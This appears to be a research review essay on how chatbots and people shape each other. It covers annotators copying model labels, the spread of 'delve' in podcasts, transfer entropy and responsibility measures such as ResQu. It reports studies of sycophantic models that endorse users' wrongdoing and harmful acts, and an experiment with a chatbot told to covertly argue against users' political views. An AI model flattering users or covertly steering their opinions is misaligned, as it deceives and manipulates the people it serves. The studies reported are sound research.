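In an invented example, the model labels 100 comments "toxic". Two careful workers each call 80 of them toxic, and their labels match on 90. One worker's label for one comment matches the other's label for a different comment 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the score is 90 − 68 = 22 points. Two workers who copy the model call every comment toxic. Their labels match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so their score is zero.

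Zhang and colleagues compared methods for detecting workers who copied or guessed some of their answers, and this method was the most robust in simulations with two real sets of subjective labels. It is less reliable if workers judge each question and then combine their answer with the model's. It also can't show where a judgement came from, so an annotator who had learned to judge exactly as the model does would score zero even without consulting it.

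### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Training a chatbot on raters' approval could produce it, because if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot scores higher by agreeing. *Characterizing the spiral* offers this explanation as a hypothesis, while *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that machine learning research has documented sycophancy under certain methods of training and evaluation.

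Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a personal conflict. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

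Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of what the user had done. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterward, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

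| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

On average, participants rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving AI's. In the first and third experiments, they were also about 13% more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a person, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

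The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people more self-critical. Cheng and colleagues also measured the effects of only one reply or conversation, so the results do not show that people's judgement changed permanently.

### When earlier models shape later ratings

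People liked being agreed with long before chatbots existed, so a preference for sycophantic answers is not in itself evidence of a machine's influence. But if chatbots can change people's vocabulary and political opinions, they may also change what people expect of a good answer. Someone who has used an agreeable assistant for a year may find an ordinary objection rude and rate the answer lower.

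In an invented example, raters who have never used a chatbot choose the more agreeable of two answers in 60 of 100 pairs, and raters who have used an agreeable chatbot choose it in 70. A developer who collects ratings only from the second group treats the 70 as a human preference and trains the next assistant to satisfy it, even though the earlier chatbot partly created that preference.

Ratings may be easy to influence in this way. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot instead of reporting one they already hold. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that these verdicts depend on who does the rating, but it doesn't show that earlier models influenced the raters.

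Cheng and colleagues did not measure that influence either, but they argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, go further and describe a closed loop in which a model's biased output changes people's decisions, and the bias then returns in the text and feedback used to train the next model. They cite hiring experiments in which people adopted a model's racial preferences. This supports the claim that models influence people, but not that the bias then passes to a new model. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, call for independent studies that follow users over time.

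Researchers could test the missing step by randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a candid assistant for several months. Both groups would then rate the same new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Any systematic difference in ratings would come from the assistant they had used. Training a separate model on each group's ratings would show whether the difference carries over to the next version.

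### Remedies and what they cost

Annotators can give their own answer before they see the machine's. The annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, first submitted their labels, their preference between two responses and a written explanation. They then saw an AI's comparison of the responses and could revise their answers. If developers keep both sets of answers, they can also measure compliance. This method requires a person to judge every item in full, although suggestions saved no time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. As the faces experiment showed, answering first does not prevent annotators from learning from earlier items.

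Developers can also have annotators label a random share of items without suggestions, much as a hospital can withhold risk scores for some patients. Ideally, these annotators would never have seen the machine's suggestions. Reliable human labels can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. At that price, 10,000 unaided examples would cost about $9,300. A much smaller sample can reveal a large effect. Schroeder and colleagues needed only 200 excerpts to find that suggestions had made one theme almost five times as common.

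Unaided raters are harder to find when the model is a chat assistant. Hiding the model's suggestion does not remove habits that raters have picked up from chatbots elsewhere, and people who have never used a chatbot probably differ in many ways from people who have.

A third remedy is to record where each label came from. For every item, developers would store the suggestion, the model version that made it, the annotator's first answer and the final one. If an error appears only in labels from annotators who saw suggestions from the version that made the error, it probably came from that version. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask AI companies to disclose their data sources and to keep old models so that researchers can trace behaviour across generations. Companies would have to pay for storage and might reveal commercial secrets.

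Developers should not use records of the machine's suggestions to delete every label that matches one. Most matching labels may be correct, and deleting them would leave only cases where the annotator and the machine disagreed. The records would also omit suggestions from any chatbot that an annotator consulted in secret.

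## Words and opinions passing between chatbots and their users

ChatGPT learned English from text that people had written, so a word that it shares with its users could have come from either side. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it did not cause any rise in people's use of a word before then. It may have caused a later rise, but so may another event of the same period or a trend that was already under way. To show that ChatGPT caused the rise, researchers also need a good estimate of how often people would have used the word without it.

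### "Delve" in recorded conversation

Early versions of ChatGPT strongly favoured certain words. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. "Delve" soon became much more common in published science, but an author can paste a sentence from ChatGPT without adopting its vocabulary. Unscripted speech is closer to unaided judgement, because speakers choose the words themselves.

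*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for such words in podcasts. The researchers have since extended their data to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million English-language episodes published from 2017 onwards and kept 824,634 (737,083 hours) in which at least two people took turns speaking and a classifier rated the speech as spontaneous. They transcribed every episode with the same software. YouTube's own transcripts would have been risky to use because they show an abrupt rise in "um" from May 2020 that probably reflects a change of software.

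The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path as "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. If the mix predicts that 2% of episodes will contain "delve" and 2.88% do, the estimated effect is a 44% increase. The researchers chose the comparison words from those that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who switch to "delve" from a word like "explore" say that word less, which would distort the comparison.

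| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the prediction | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample from all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The 44% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The researchers repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words, and none departed from its prediction as sharply as "delve" did. Use of "delve" fell slightly in sports podcasts.

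The pattern extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted, 13 of them reliably, and only two reliably declined. The researchers repeated the test for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found no change in the trend of these words. The change was largest when they placed the break in the trend in September 2023, about ten months after the real release. A delay is plausible because people need time to encounter the words, but it leaves more room for other causes.

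The later fall in "delve" is harder to interpret. Its use dropped below the predicted level, but it should only have returned to that level if speakers had simply stopped encountering the word. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing. Developers also changed their models, and GPT-5 uses the word less than human authors do. Speakers and models began using "delve" less at about the same time, perhaps because speakers and developers were reacting to the same public mockery. Someone who compared only 2022 with 2026 would miss the earlier rise.

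### Choosing the comparison words

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared the use of 20 AI-associated words with that of their synonyms in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after it. Use of the AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, while use of the synonyms rose by a negligible 3%.

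Comparing a word with its synonyms can reveal a change of subject that a comparison with the words in the synthetic control would not. If podcasts had turned to subjects that call for words like "delve" and "explore", both words would have become more common. But every switch from "explore" to "delve" counts twice, as a gain for one word and a loss for the other. The two studies have opposite weaknesses but agree on the direction of the change, which makes the result more credible.

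The studies agree less about individual words. Anderson and colleagues found a 47% rise in "delve", close to the 44% in the larger study, but this was an increase from about 30 uses to 50 and could be due to chance. "Realm" and "crucial", which language models also overuse, became reliably less common.

Many of the AI-associated words were already spreading before 2022. A synthetic control matches a word's earlier trend, so it accounts for steady growth but not for a word that was about to become popular anyway. Anderson and colleagues point out that "awesome" and "touch base" once spread quickly without AI. They conclude that a firm causal claim would require following individual speakers and recording how much AI-generated language each had encountered. Neither study had data on which speakers had used ChatGPT.

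### An experiment with synonyms

Yakura and colleagues tested the effect on individuals in a randomized experiment. The 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that described each target image. For each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the chatbot used one word, chosen at random. After each round, participants described the target aloud. They then did three minutes of unrelated puzzles and described new pictures without the chatbot.

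In this withdrawal test, participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When later asked to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Since the researchers assigned the words at random, the preference must have come from the chatbot. However, the test was in the same session, and participants described pictures for a supposed future player of the same game. They may have kept using the chatbot's terms because these had worked, without changing how they would speak elsewhere. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people. People pick up words from whoever they talk to, and a chatbot differs mainly in that millions of people talk to the same one.

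### How the models came to favour these words

Chatbots did not invent "delve", an old English word, but their frequent use of it needs explaining. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had surged in biomedical abstracts and were overused by ChatGPT. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news texts and earlier scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, but it probably included such texts, so simple imitation is unlikely to explain the overuse.

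The later stages of training are a more likely source. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama continue the same scientific abstracts. Developers had trained the first only to predict text and had trained the second further, partly on human preferences between answers. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the first version's output and 124.9 times in the second's. The further training also included examples of how to follow instructions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human preferences.

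To test whether people prefer such words, the researchers recruited 400 participants. They recruited 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants chose between two abstracts with the same content and about the same length, one of which contained more of the favoured words. Nearly half failed quality checks. The others preferred the abstract with more favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

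Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made as many as 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 2.4 points from an even split could be due to chance. A real preference of this size could still matter, because training can magnify a slight regularity in human answers, as it did with the network in the faces experiment.

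The participants had also been exposed to ChatGPT for some time, so their choices do not show what raters preferred before it existed. They chose the version with more favoured words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. The researchers noticed this difference only afterwards. Readers may have begun to recognise and dislike the word, which would mean that earlier models had influenced later ratings.

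Two studies do not support the popular explanation that "delve" came from African raters. A 2024 *Guardian* article stated that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. In 2024, Juzek and Ward had likewise found no variety of English in which the overused words were especially common, although most of their samples contained only about a million words.

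*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words for care, emphasis and importance are among the most overused in several languages, so an English dialect is unlikely to fully explain the overuse.

These findings do not rule out the raters' influence, because people may reward words they seldom use. Raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take a formal word as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, and Juzek and Ward suggest that models may have picked up a change in language already under way among younger people. In that case, young speakers could have brought the same words to podcasts that young raters brought to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would have accelerated the change. Companies could help settle the question by publishing their preference data and describing who supplied it.

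### Measuring who leads

When researchers have a record of both parties turn by turn, they can measure whether one party's behaviour helps to predict the other's. Transfer entropy is the extra information that one party's past gives about the other's next step once the other's own past is known. For a source Y and a target X:

T(Y→X) = H(next X | past X) − H(next X | past X and past Y)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain result has none.

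In an invented example, a chatbot and a person each choose between "explore" (0) and "delve" (1) over nine turns. The person always repeats the chatbot's previous choice.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The person's own previous word does not help predict their next one. They say 0 four times before the last turn, and follow it with 0 twice and 1 twice. The split is also even after a 1, so the uncertainty about the next word is one bit. Knowing the chatbot's previous word as well removes all of that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from chatbot to person is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

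The transfer entropy from the person to the chatbot is zero, because each combination of their previous words occurs twice, and the chatbot's next word is 0 once and 1 once. The two agree in only five of the nine turns, so counting agreements would not reveal that the person is copying the chatbot. If the person copied the chatbot only 80% of the time in a long conversation where the chatbot chose its words at random, the transfer entropy from the chatbot to the person would fall to about 0.28 bits.

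*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to people talking with a robot on wheels. An operator steered the robot and spoke through it by video call. Every tenth of a second, the researchers recorded the robot's movement and its distance from the participant. They trained a neural network to predict the next distance using the previous two seconds of recordings. They then hid the robot's movements from 2 to 0.5 seconds earlier and measured how much more uncertain the prediction became.

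Hiding the movements made the most difference just after the robot finished moving forward and when it began to move back. Participants tended to step away after the robot had stopped approaching and to follow as soon as it retreated. Turning on the spot seemed to matter little.

The data came from six participants and lasted about 15 minutes in total. Jiang and colleagues picked out peaks in the estimates without testing how high peaks would be by chance. They measured only the robot's influence on the person, although the operator could see the participant and may have been responding to them. The reactions came within two seconds, whereas an association effect would have to outlast the conversation.

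### When prediction misleads

The nine turns in the example would look the same if the person never saw the chatbot's words and both took their words from a news site, the chatbot immediately and the person one turn later. The transfer entropy from chatbot to person would still be one bit, because the chatbot's words would still predict the person's, but switching off the chatbot would not affect the person's words. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) distinguish this kind of prediction from causal effect, which researchers can measure by changing the source from outside and observing how the recipient responds.

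Transfer entropy can also miss a real influence. If a chatbot says "delve" in every turn, its past never varies and so carries no information about what the person will say next, and the transfer entropy is zero even if the person learned the word from the chatbot. A machine with a constant bias, like the network in the faces experiment, could change people considerably without any measurable transfer.

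Standard significance tests do not solve these problems, and they can fail badly when both parties are still learning. A common test shuffles the source's sequence many times and reports an influence if the real transfer entropy is higher than in about 95% of the shuffled versions. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on pairs of learning programs from separate runs of two simulated games. The paired programs had never interacted, so the test should have reported an influence in about 5% of pairs. It reported one in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other.

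All the programs tried many random actions at first and fewer as training went on. Each program's past therefore indicated how far training had advanced, which helped to predict any other program's behaviour. Shuffling a whole sequence destroys this trend, so the real sequence looked more informative than the shuffled one.

| Method | False alarms, social dilemma | False alarms, coordination game |
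|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole sequence | 100% | 99.95% |
| Leave out the early phase of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within short blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks preserves the trend, and when the researchers added real links of a certain strength to the social dilemma, this method still detected 82.5% of them. But its false-alarm rate rose to 9.8% in a version of that game with four learners. A chatbot that developers keep updating and people who are getting used to it would also both drift over time, so a positive result from the standard test would be weak evidence of a link between them.

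### Eight weeks of covert argument

Random assignment avoids these difficulties because the researchers decide who is exposed to the influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used it to test whether a chatbot can change opinions unnoticed. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight more weeks.

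In one group, the chatbot was instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, each user in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
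|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The researchers added the percentage-point comparison after seeing the data, and the one-point shift could be due to chance. The large effect of the open conversation fits earlier work. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

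The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. In all, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Among people who received them because of their group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for covert arguments later received more than twice as many as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation,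 compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while the last covert argument could have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, since the researchers could not assign openings at random, but some of the tenfold difference may have arisen because the covert persuasion had more time to fade. The researchers did not measure how much of the 21-point shift remained eight weeks later.

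The result is strong evidence against the common fear that a company could substantially change users' opinions on a chosen issue by quietly altering a chatbot's instructions. Even the top of the confidence interval is a small effect. People in the covert group also noticed the influence to some extent. They were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the others did.

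It is weaker evidence about influences that are present in every answer. A chatbot can mention basic income only when the conversation allows it, but its vocabulary, tone and way of framing a problem appear whatever the subject. The synonym experiment suggests that people take up words easily and without noticing, perhaps because using a different word takes no effort and contradicts no belief. Velez and colleagues also tested opposition to users' views, whereas sycophantic chatbots tend to agree with users. Eight weeks of agreement might make people more certain of what they already think, but the experiment had no group that would show this.

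### Whether shared language becomes less diverse

The chatbot in the persuasion experiment did not learn from its users, so that study covers only half of a feedback loop. If developers train each new model on what users of the last one write and say, language could become less varied with every round. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, Yakura warns that people "could lose language diversity" this way.

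The podcast results cast doubt on the assumption that human speech is independent of earlier models, which is part of its appeal as training data. Even unscripted conversation now contains some word choices typical of these models, so a developer who removed all AI-generated text would still be training on the speech of people who had learned words from AI.

Yakura and colleagues illustrate the spread with a simulation in which speakers copy words from their neighbours in a network, but one source never changes its preferred word. When this source is connected to many speakers, its word spreads much further than when it is an ordinary member of the network, and reaches people who have no contact with it. Because the source cannot learn from the speakers, the simulation represents broadcasting and does not test whether people and models would reinforce each other.

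The evidence for a loss of variety is also weak so far. If words that ChatGPT overuses were replacing others, the words it underuses should have become rarer in podcasts, but the researchers found no such decline. A loop can break, as it did with "delve", when people start to dislike a word and developers respond.

The synonym experiment could be extended to test whether word preferences also pass from people to machines. The researchers could train one copy of a model on the later descriptions from people whose chatbot had said "cup", and another on those from people whose chatbot had said "mug". If each copy then favoured its group's word, the preference would have passed from a machine to people and on to another machine.

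## Measuring a person's share of responsibility

A calculation similar to transfer entropy can estimate how much a person contributed to a joint decision, which matters when the decision causes harm. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed it as a measure of causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on the outcome. Causal responsibility differs from role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, and from legal liability, since the law may hold a person fully liable for an outcome they barely influenced.

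### The uncertainty a machine leaves

In the ResQu model, a person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything the machine observed, concluded and chose:

share = H(outcome | machine) / H(outcome)

H is again the uncertainty in bits, or entropy, which equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible results. If the machine only advises and the person decides, the outcome is the person's decision, X, and the machine's part is its advice, Y:

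share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

In a hypothetical example, an alarm flags 50 of 100 payments as suspicious, and two operators each decide which of the 100 to block. Each operator blocks 50, so the uncertainty about a decision is one bit for both.

| Operator | Blocked, of 50 flagged | Blocked, of 50 not flagged | Uncertainty left once we know the alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
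| Often overrides the alarm | 35 | 15 | 0.88 bits | 88% |
| Almost never overrides it | 49 | 1 | 0.14 bits | 14% |

Once we know whether the alarm sounded, the first operator has a 70% chance of making one decision and a 30% chance of making the other. The remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or 0.88. This operator's share is therefore 88%, even though they overrode the alarm on only 30% of payments, because the share measures how unpredictable a person is to someone who knows the machine's advice. This can differ from influence. An operator who always did the opposite of what the alarm suggested would have a share of zero, and one who tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

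Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility held by a perfectly rational operator who authorises the targets of an automated weapon. They assumed that the operator and the machine work towards the same result but observe different evidence. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. A rule that keeps a person in the loop can therefore leave that person with almost no influence.

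### Calculated, measured and perceived shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the calculated share of responsibility with what people did and with their own impressions. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors. They used the length of a rectangle to judge whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed a classification system's result. Defective items were longer on average, but their range of lengths overlapped with that of non-defective items.

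The researchers varied this overlap to give half the participants weak evidence and the other half strong evidence. Everyone worked with a weak system, which was right about 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right about 87% of the time. A participant who made the best use of the weak evidence alone would have been about as accurate as the weak system, and one who did the same with the strong evidence would have been about as accurate as the strong system. In the second experiment, 30 students had weak evidence and worked with two strong systems. One of these was tuned so heavily to avoid missing defects that it flagged 80% of items, only about half of which were defective.

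| Participant's own evidence | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Participants' rating of their contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

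The calculated and measured shares correlate at 0.98 across the six rows, but the model was far off in both rows where it predicted 12%. The participants in those two rows relied too much on their own perception. In the first experiment, they would have done better by copying the strong system every time, so their larger share of responsibility came with worse decisions.

Participants' ratings also followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94. However, they were rating how much they had used or needed the system, not whether they felt answerable for the result. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A separate question was whether a person using the system remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, participants with weak evidence and a strong system gave this 4.3 out of 7, although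 they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two scales are not directly comparable, but people may hold someone responsible for more than that person contributed.

The measured share can also be too low when the person and the machine are both usually right. If a participant with strong evidence had ignored the strong system completely, their answers would still often have matched the system's, and the same formula would have put the participant's share at about 77% instead of 100%. The formula counts this agreement as the machine's influence even though the advice didn't cause it. Hiding the advice in randomly chosen cases, as in the Dane County bail trial, would show how much of the agreement the advice caused.

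### Two cases in which the share misses the origin

Suppose a loan officer has refused seasonal workers for years, and the bank trains a machine on those decisions. The officer now accepts every recommendation. Of 100 new files, 50 come from seasonal workers. The machine refuses these and approves the rest, and the officer does the same. The uncertainty about a decision is one bit, and knowing the machine's answer removes all of it:

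share = 0 / 1 = 0

The officer has no share in the refusals, although the machine's rule came from the officer. If the officer had approved seasonal workers in the past, the machine would approve them now.

In the reverse case, the machine wrongly refuses seasonal workers, and the officer gradually adopts the rule. The bank then switches the machine off, and the officer judges the same 100 files alone. There is no advice to reduce the uncertainty, so all of it remains:

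share = 1 / 1 = 100%

The formula now assigns the officer all of the responsibility, although they would have approved the seasonal workers without the machine's influence. Similarly, it would assign participants in the tissue experiments full responsibility for the planted errors they kept making after the assistant was gone.

The bank could run a saved copy of the machine on the officer's files and use its answers as Y. The officer's share would then be zero, even if the machine had learned the rule from the officer.

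Douer and Meyer do not claim to cover such histories. Their model assumes that the person, the machine and the environment behave the same way over time. While people are still learning, Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles. It would settle in both loan examples, at zero in one and at 100% in the other, without showing where the rule came from. In the experiments, the first 50 trials with each system were practice, so the measured shares describe people who had already adapted to that system.

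*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) extends the model to single past decisions. It compares the probabilities a rational person would infer from the machine's information alone, from their own information alone, and from both. The closer the combined estimate is to the one from the person's own information, the larger the person's share of responsibility. In the paper's example, a system's alarm implies a 72% chance that a threat is real, what the operator saw implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%. The operator's share is 79%. Dismissing the alarm was reasonable, even though the threat turned out to be real. But if the operator had learned from the machine how to read the evidence, this calculation would count the machine's influence as the operator's own information.

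Other researchers assign causal responsibility by considering what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider a machine that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. They hold the person responsible for a mistake only if the machine flagged the case and the person would have made the same mistake alone. Otherwise, they hold the machine and the designer of its flagging mechanism responsible. But an officer who has adopted the machine's error would now make it alone, so they would still hold the officer responsible for that mistake in a flagged case. Their model represents the case, the machine's output, the person's review and the final decision, but not how the person or the machine learned to decide.

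A causal model could include this history by using separate variables for the officer before and after working with the machine. Researchers could then ask what the officer would have decided without ever having used the machine. They can answer this for a group by randomly assigning officers to work with or without the machine, but they can learn much less about one officer whose earlier unaided judgement nobody recorded.

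### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. While Uber's system was driving, it disabled the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

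The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause in its full report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. The NTSB listed two further factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department provided too little oversight. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

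The operator bore some responsibility, because watching the road was her job. But Uber had asked her to monitor a machine that rarely needed help and to take over at a moment's notice, which people do badly. An investigation that looked only at her phone use would have missed the problem with the task itself.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 resembled the officer who works alone after learning from a machine. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose, although lowering it would have prevented a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus aircraft, and Elish cites the suggestion that a loss of manual skill was a main reason they did not recover. American news outlets, however, emphasised the pilots' errors. The ResQu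 formula would also attribute most of what happened after the autopilot disconnected to the pilots, even if years of automation had left them unprepared.

Elish draws on a few well-known accidents and their news coverage, which cannot show how often operators take undue blame. In one of her cases, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators, after a software error in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish points out that the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the overdoses.

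### Hiding behind the machine

People may also use a machine to escape blame they deserve. In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, 2021) suggests that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

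The advantage seems smaller when the machine only gives advice. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It* (2022) tested scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which a decision appeared racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, but a human adviser reduced the blame by about as much. In other experiments, replacing a human adviser or partner with a machine made no detectable difference to blame or guilt. Much of the reduction in blame may therefore come from having any adviser, whether human or machine.

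People also seem to give machines more credit than blame. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes a study in which participants considered AI assistants partly responsible for outcomes, but more often for good ones than bad ones.

These findings are compatible with the moral crumple zone, because an operator can receive less blame than someone who decided alone and still receive more than their control over the machine would justify. The experiments test how blame changes when a machine or another person is involved, whereas Elish compares an operator's blame to their control.

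If courts used the measured ResQu share to assign blame, operators could more easily avoid blame by deferring to the machine. An operator who approves every recommendation without reading the file has a share of zero, just like one who reads every file but has nothing to add. Comparing the measured share with the share calculated for a rational operator can help distinguish the two. If a rational operator would have contributed 87% and the real one contributed 5%, the real operator probably ignored useful information. The comparison does not show where that operator's habits came from.

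### Who should answer when the origin is unknown

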